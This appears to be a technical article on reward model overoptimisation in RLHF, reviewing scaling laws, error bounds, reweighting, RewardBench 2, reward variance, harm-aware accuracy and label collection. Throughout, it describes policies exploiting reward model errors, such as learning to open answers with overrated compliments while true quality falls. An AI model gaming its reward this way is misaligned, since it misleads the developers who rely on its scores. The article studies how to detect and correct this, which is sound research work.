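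Best-of-N selection can choose an overrated response only if the language model writes one in its N attempts. Reinforcement learning repeats the selection thousands of times and updates the policy each time, so it can make a rare kind of overrated response common. For example, if the reward model overrates answers that open with a compliment, the policy may eventually open most of its answers with one.

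Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a large "gold" reward model in place of people, trained smaller reward models on its labels, and then optimised against the smaller models. The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the gold score rose, levelled off and eventually fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one, the gold score approximately followed

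best-of-N: d(a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: d(a − b × log d)

where a and b are constants fitted separately for each method. The first curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and the second at d = e^(a/b − 1). Larger reward models and more training data allowed more optimisation before the gold score fell.

These formulas describe the gold reward, not the share of pairs that the reward model ranks correctly. They could help a developer decide when to stop optimising, but fitting a and b requires some measure of true reward.

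### A bound with three parts

*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) bounds the difference between a policy's measured value and its true value. The value is the average reward minus β times the average log ratio, where β is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. A response's log ratio is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the policy to its probability under the starting model.

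The measured value differs from the true one for three reasons. Developers use a limited number of prompts, n, with K responses to each. They use a learned reward instead of the true one. And they often clip log ratios to between −τ and τ, because rare extreme values make training unstable. With probability at least 1 − δ, the difference is at most the sum of three terms:

- sampling error: (1 + 2βτ) × [√(log(4/δ)/(2n)) + √(log(4/δ)/(2nK))]
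- reward shift error: C × √L
- clipping error: β × the average amount that clipping removes from the log ratio

Here L is the reward model's mean squared error on responses like those in its training data, with all rewards between 0 and 1. The coverage coefficient C measures how far the policy has moved from those responses:

C² = average over training responses of (probability under the policy / probability in the training data)²

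With 2,000 prompts, four responses to each, β = 0.05, τ = 10 and 95% confidence, the sampling error is at most 0.10. More prompts would reduce it, but they would not affect the other two terms.

The reward shift error can be much larger. Suppose 1% of training responses open with a compliment. The reward model gives these a reward of 1 instead of the correct 0, and scores all the others correctly. Its root-mean-square error, √L, is then 0.1. If reinforcement learning raises the share of compliments to 50%, C is 5.0 and the bound on the error is 0.50. The actual error is also 0.50, because the reward model overrates half of the responses by 1. A held-out test would hardly detect this flaw. Only 2% of random pairs contain exactly one such response, so even if the reward model ranked all of those pairs wrongly, its accuracy would fall by at most 2 percentage points.

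For best-of-N selection with no ties, C is N/√(2N − 1), which is 2.9 for N = 16 and 5.7 for N = 64. Reinforcement learning can make C much larger because small changes at each token multiply across the response. If each of 200 tokens multiplies C² by 1.05, C is about 130. If √L is 0.1, the bound C√L is then 13, which is useless when no reward can be wrong by more than 1.

Developers can't calculate the reward shift term because, as Tang and colleagues acknowledge, L is typically not observable from pairwise labels, which only give information about reward differences. The bound is more useful for finding the source of a problem, because C is at most the product of one factor for the change in prompts and another for the change in responses, and each change requires different new data.

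The clipping term also gives a rule for choosing τ. A slightly higher τ increases the sampling error but reduces the clipping error, and these changes cancel when the share of log ratios beyond τ is twice the expression in square brackets. In the example, this means clipping about 10% of the log ratios.

### Reweighting old pairs

A developer who can't afford new labels could give more weight to old pairs that resemble the policy's current output. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, multiply each pair's loss by

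w = [π_new(y₁) / π_old(y₁)] × [π_new(y₂) / π_old(y₂)]

where π_old(y) is the probability that the original model writes response y, and π_new(y) is the probability under the current policy. If both responses have become twice as likely, the pair has a weight of 4. On average, the weighted loss on the old pairs equals the loss on pairs that the current policy would write.

With unlimited data, reweighting matters only if the reward model can't represent the true reward exactly. Training then has to accept larger errors on some responses to reduce errors on others, and reweighting gives priority to accuracy on the new responses.

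The same weights could also turn an old held-out test into an estimate for the new policy, but a few pairs would dominate the average. If the pairs are independent, the effective sample size is roughly the number of pairs divided by the average of w². That average is C⁴ because each pair contains two responses. For a policy that picks the best of 16 responses, C⁴ is 68, so 1,200 held-out pairs would have an effective sample size of about 18. Ackermann and colleagues' error bound for training has a similar problem because it is proportional to the largest weight. A largest weight of 10 requires 100 times as many pairs as a largest weight of 1 for the same guarantee.

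#### How much does reweighting help?

In the language-model experiments, Ackermann and colleagues trained a policy on 100,000 samples, retrained the reward model with weights, and then continued training the policy. In each new round, they penalised drift from the latest policy instead of the original one. They used a gold reward model with 8 billion parameters to label the training data and evaluate the results. The table gives win rates against reference responses.

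| Task | Policy | Ordinary reinforcement learning | Two rounds | Three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarisation | Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Summarisation | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Summarisation | Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Summarisation | Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Chat | Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Chat | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

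The method clearly helped on summarisation, but reweighting may not be the reason. To stop a few pairs from dominating, the team raised the weights to the power 0.001. A pair that has become a million times as likely then has a weight of only 1.014, so the retrained reward model learns from almost the same loss as before.

A separate test with Pythia 1B supports this doubt. Ordinary reinforcement learning won 59.6% of comparisons. Changing the drift penalty while keeping the original reward model raised this to 67.5%, and the full method with two rounds reached 68.6%. The new penalty accounts for 7.9 of the 9.0 points gained. The remaining 1.1 points are less than the 2 to 3 points by which results for the same method varied between runs in the main experiment, and this test trained each method only once.

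Ackermann and colleagues also repeated the experiment with GPT-4.1 nano as both labeller and judge. The win rate rose from 57.0% to 70.4% after three rounds. Neither experiment used human labellers, so it is unclear how well the method works with people's preferences.

### Do benchmark scores predict results?

Many developers choose a reward model by its score on a public benchmark. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested how well this works. Its benchmark has 1,865 prompts on factual accuracy, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, relevance and questions with several right answers. For most prompts, the reward model has to score one correct response above three incorrect ones, so random guessing would succeed 25% of the time.

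The first experiment used best-of-N selection. Tulu 3 8B SFT, a language model that had not yet had preference training, wrote 16 answers to each question in seven standard tests, and each of 113 reward models picked one answer for each question. The correlation between the reward models' benchmark scores and the quality of their picks was strong, at 0.87, but the reward models varied widely in quality, which tends to raise a correlation. The benchmark is less reliable for choosing between two decent reward models. For example, one that scored 55.6 made better picks than one that scored 66.7.

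The second test used 17 of the reward models to train the same language model with PPO. The language model's average score on nine tests was 54.1 before training.

| Reward models | Number | Benchmark score | Best-of-16 result | Policy's score after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model family and prompts as the policy | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Same, but trained on reversed preferences | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
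| Built from a different model | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Trained on different prompts | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |

A very low benchmark score predicted a poor PPO result, but above about 50 the score no longer predicted the result. Among the nine matched reward models, the one that scored 49.8 produced a slightly better policy than the one that scored 68.7. The three reward models with the highest scores produced worse policies than any of the nine did, even though they were the best at picking answers.

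Those three came from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and the policy was a Tulu model. Both were built from the same pretrained Llama model, so even a shared origin was not enough. Malik and colleagues recommend using a high-scoring reward model's recipe to train a new one, with a starting model and training prompts that match the policy's, instead of using the high-scoring model itself. They found the same pattern with other benchmarks.

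The cause of the mismatch is less clear. Malik and colleagues found that reward models slightly favour text from the language model they were built on, so a mismatched reward model might push the policy towards another model's style. Because they reported each policy's best checkpoint, a score near 54.1 could come from a policy that barely learned or from one that improved a little before getting much worse. These tests measure skills such as mathematics, so they don't show which policy's answers people would prefer.

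### Accurate reward models that teach slowly

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains why accuracy may not be enough. Reinforcement learning makes a response more likely if it scores above the policy's average and less likely if below. If all the likely responses have nearly the same score, each update is tiny, even when the scores are in exactly the right order.

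They measure this with reward variance, which is the variance of the scores the reward model gives to the policy's own responses to a prompt. It equals half the average squared reward difference between two responses. They prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

(average reward variance)^(−1/3)

Suppose one reward model scores good responses 0.9 and bad ones 0.1, and another scores them 0.51 and 0.49. If the policy writes equal numbers of good and bad responses, the variances of the scores are 0.16 and 0.0001. The two reward models are equally accurate, but the lower limit on training time is about 12 times as high for the second.

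In this example, a developer could multiply the second model's scores by 40, so Razin and colleagues put reward models on a common scale before comparing them. Rescaling can't help a reward model that gives some rare responses very different scores but gives nearly the same score to the responses the policy usually writes. They prove that training with a reward model of this kind can be arbitrarily slow even if it is perfectly accurate, and that training can be fast with an almost completely inaccurate reward model if it singles out one very good response. Reward variance also depends on the policy, so a reward model can work well for one language model and badly for another.

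Razin and colleagues used Pythia 2.8B as the policy and a separate reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward. They trained five reward models with different shares of pairs written by the policy. The other pairs came from UltraFeedback, whose responses were written by other language models. They made a sixth by compressing the true reward's scores without changing their order.

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's pairs | Accuracy on UltraFeedback pairs |
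|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of training pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Compressed true reward | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The compressed true reward improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of epochs, training on one of the learned reward models raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward did. But with longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the learned reward models and could fall.

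After one epoch, the correlation between reward variance and the gain in true reward was 0.83, compared with −0.28 for accuracy on the policy's pairs. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. These correlations come from only a few reward models. One was perfectly accurate but designed so that the policy would improve slowly, which partly explains why accuracy appears unhelpful. For best-of-N selection, by contrast, Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal, which is consistent with the stronger correlation that Malik and colleagues found there.

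The table also shows that a held-out estimate can mislead even before reinforcement learning begins. The reward model trained only on UltraFeedback was right on 76.2% of UltraFeedback pairs but only 58.7% of pairs from the policy. Training entirely on the policy's pairs raised accuracy on those pairs only to 66.0%, so much of the gap probably arises because two responses from one small model are often close in quality. A mixture looks like a good compromise, because training with 75% of pairs from the policy gave almost as high an accuracy on the policy's pairs as training with 100%, and accuracy on UltraFeedback was 10 points higher.

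### Counting only harmful errors

Ordinary accuracy gives every wrongly ranked pair the same weight. Shang, Strauss and colleagues argue in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) that some errors hardly affect reinforcement learning and that others help. If the reward model scores a bad response wrongly but still below the policy's average, training will generally make that response less likely. Errors on responses the policy almost never writes also have little effect.

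A reward model's error can help training if it lowers the score of a common but mediocre response. Suppose the best response has a true reward of 1, a mediocre one has 0.8 and all others have −1. If the mediocre response is much more likely at first, training can make the policy write it almost every time. The updates then become very small, and the policy may take a long time to reach the best response. If the reward model wrongly scores the mediocre response at −1, training no longer favours it over the best response's other competitors, which prevents this delay.

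From this theory, Shang and colleagues derive harm-aware accuracy. It counts a pair as correct if

score of the rejected response < the larger of (score of the preferred response, average score of the policy's responses)

For example, suppose the preferred response scores 0.2, the rejected one scores 0.5, and the policy's responses average 1.0. This is an error under ordinary accuracy but not under harm-aware accuracy. If the rejected response scored 1.4, it would be an error under both.

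Shang and colleagues trained four language models with each of 13 reward models and treated ArmoRM's scores as the true reward. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the gain in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but the rank correlations were all below 0.4, and some were negative. With 13 reward models, a correlation for any one language model would have to be about 0.56 to differ clearly from zero. Giving less weight to improbable responses didn't consistently help.

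Harm-aware accuracy could also miss the problem a developer most needs to find, a reward model that greatly overrates the policy's own style. The policy's average score may then be higher than the score of every response in the test set, in which case harm-aware accuracy would be 100% however badly the model ranked the test pairs. It is therefore safer to report harm-aware accuracy alongside ordinary accuracy.

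### Reward models implied by a trained policy

DPO uses no separate reward model, but the policy it trains can still score responses. The implicit reward is

r(x, y) = β × log [π(y | x) / π_start(y | x)]

where π is the trained policy and π_start is the model before training. A developer could use this score to rank new responses. However, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, found that implicit reward models often generalise less well than explicit ones, especially when the wording of the responses changes. They trace the difference to a greater reliance on particular tokens.

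For example, suppose labellers prefer the one-word answer "Yes" to "No", and training changes only the policy's final layer, which has a separate set of weights for each word. Training raises the score for "Yes" and lowers the score for "No", but doesn't change the weights for "Sure" or "Nope". The ratio between the probabilities of "Sure" and "Nope" therefore stays the same, so their implicit rewards are equal and don't indicate which answer is better.

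An explicit reward model processes the answer before scoring it. If the network represents "Yes" and "Sure" similarly, and "No" and "Nope" similarly, a final layer trained to score "Yes" above "No" will also score "Sure" above "Nope". Developers usually train the whole network, so an implicit reward model can also learn something about words it hasn't seen in training, but its score still depends on the probability of each exact token.

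A better reward model doesn't always lead to a better policy. In Ackermann and colleagues' summarisation tests, ordinary reinforcement learning with an explicit reward model did better than DPO for two of the four language models and worse for the other two.

### Collecting fresh labels

The most direct check is to sample responses from the current policy and ask people to compare them. Suppose a developer collects one pair for each of 300 new prompts, and the reward model ranks 70% of them correctly. The standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3/300), or 2.6 percentage points, so the 95% interval is 64.8% to 75.2%. If 20 people label 15 pairs each, with the correlation of 0.02 assumed earlier, the standard error rises to 3.0 points.

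Three hundred pairs are enough to detect a large drop in accuracy but not a small one. If the original held-out estimate had a standard error of 2.3 points, the difference between the two estimates has a standard error of 3.5 points. The test would then detect a true drop of 10 points about 80% of the time, but a drop of 5 points only about 30% of the time. Detecting a 5-point drop 80% of the time would take about 1,400 independent pairs from each source.

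The reward model's agreement with people may also drop because the policy's responses have become more alike, which makes them harder for people to rank too, rather than because the reward model has become less reliable. Asking a second person to judge each pair would help to distinguish these explanations. If people also agree with each other less often than before, harder pairs probably account for part of the drop.

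A more serious weakness of comparing two responses from the same policy is that it can miss errors they share. If every response now opens with a compliment that the reward model overrates, the error is the same for both and cancels out of the reward difference. The reward model's accuracy on these pairs could stay at 70% while the policy gets steadily worse. The developer therefore also needs pairs with one response from the current policy and one from the starting model.

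| Pair | What it tests | Standard error with 300 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Two responses from the current policy | Whether the reward model still ranks its responses correctly | 2.6 points at 70% accuracy |
| One response from the current policy, one from the starting model | Whether people think the policy has improved as much as the scores suggest | 2.8 points at a 60% win rate |
| Two responses from the starting model | Whether the new labellers or prompts explain a change in accuracy | 2.6 points at 70% accuracy |

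For the mixed pairs, the developer compares how often people choose the policy's response with the average probability of winning that the reward model predicted for it. With 300 pairs, if the model predicts 90% and people choose the policy's response 60% of the time, the gap is more than ten standard errors, so this sample is more than enough to detect severe overoptimisation. Repeating the test at several checkpoints would show when people stop preferring the newer policy, even if its scores are still rising.

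#### Ensembles

Developers can check many more responses with an ensemble, a set of separately trained reward models. If the models give a response widely different scores, those scores are unreliable. The developer can send that response to labellers or use the lowest score as the reward. Razin and colleagues point out that combining reward models may also make low reward variance less likely.

Reward models trained on the same pairs share many errors. Suppose each of five models has errors with a standard deviation of 1, and the correlation between any two models' errors is 0.6. Averaging their scores reduces the standard deviation only to 0.82, and adding more such models can't bring it below 0.77. Disagreement between the models reveals only the part of the error that they don't share. If all the labellers overlooked the same kind of mistake, all five models may agree in giving high scores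 to responses that contain it.

Eisenstein and colleagues similarly found in *Helping or Herding?* (2024) that ensembles reduced the exploitation of reward model errors but did not eliminate it. Ensembles whose members were pretrained separately worked better than those whose members differed only in the random seed for fine-tuning, but even the separately pretrained models shared some errors. An ensemble is therefore a good way to choose which responses people should check, but agreement among its models can't replace human labels.

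#### Retraining on the policy's responses

If the fresh labels reveal a problem, the developer can add them to the training data and retrain the reward model. Razin and colleagues' results suggest combining them with older pairs, since training only on the policy's own responses lowered accuracy on other responses. Mixed pairs are also worth including because they can correct an error that affects all of the current policy's responses.

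A developer with 600 fresh pairs might use 300 to retrain the reward model and keep the other 300 to check it. The result would apply only to the current policy, because further training against the new reward model will change the responses again. The developer therefore needs to collect new labels after each round.
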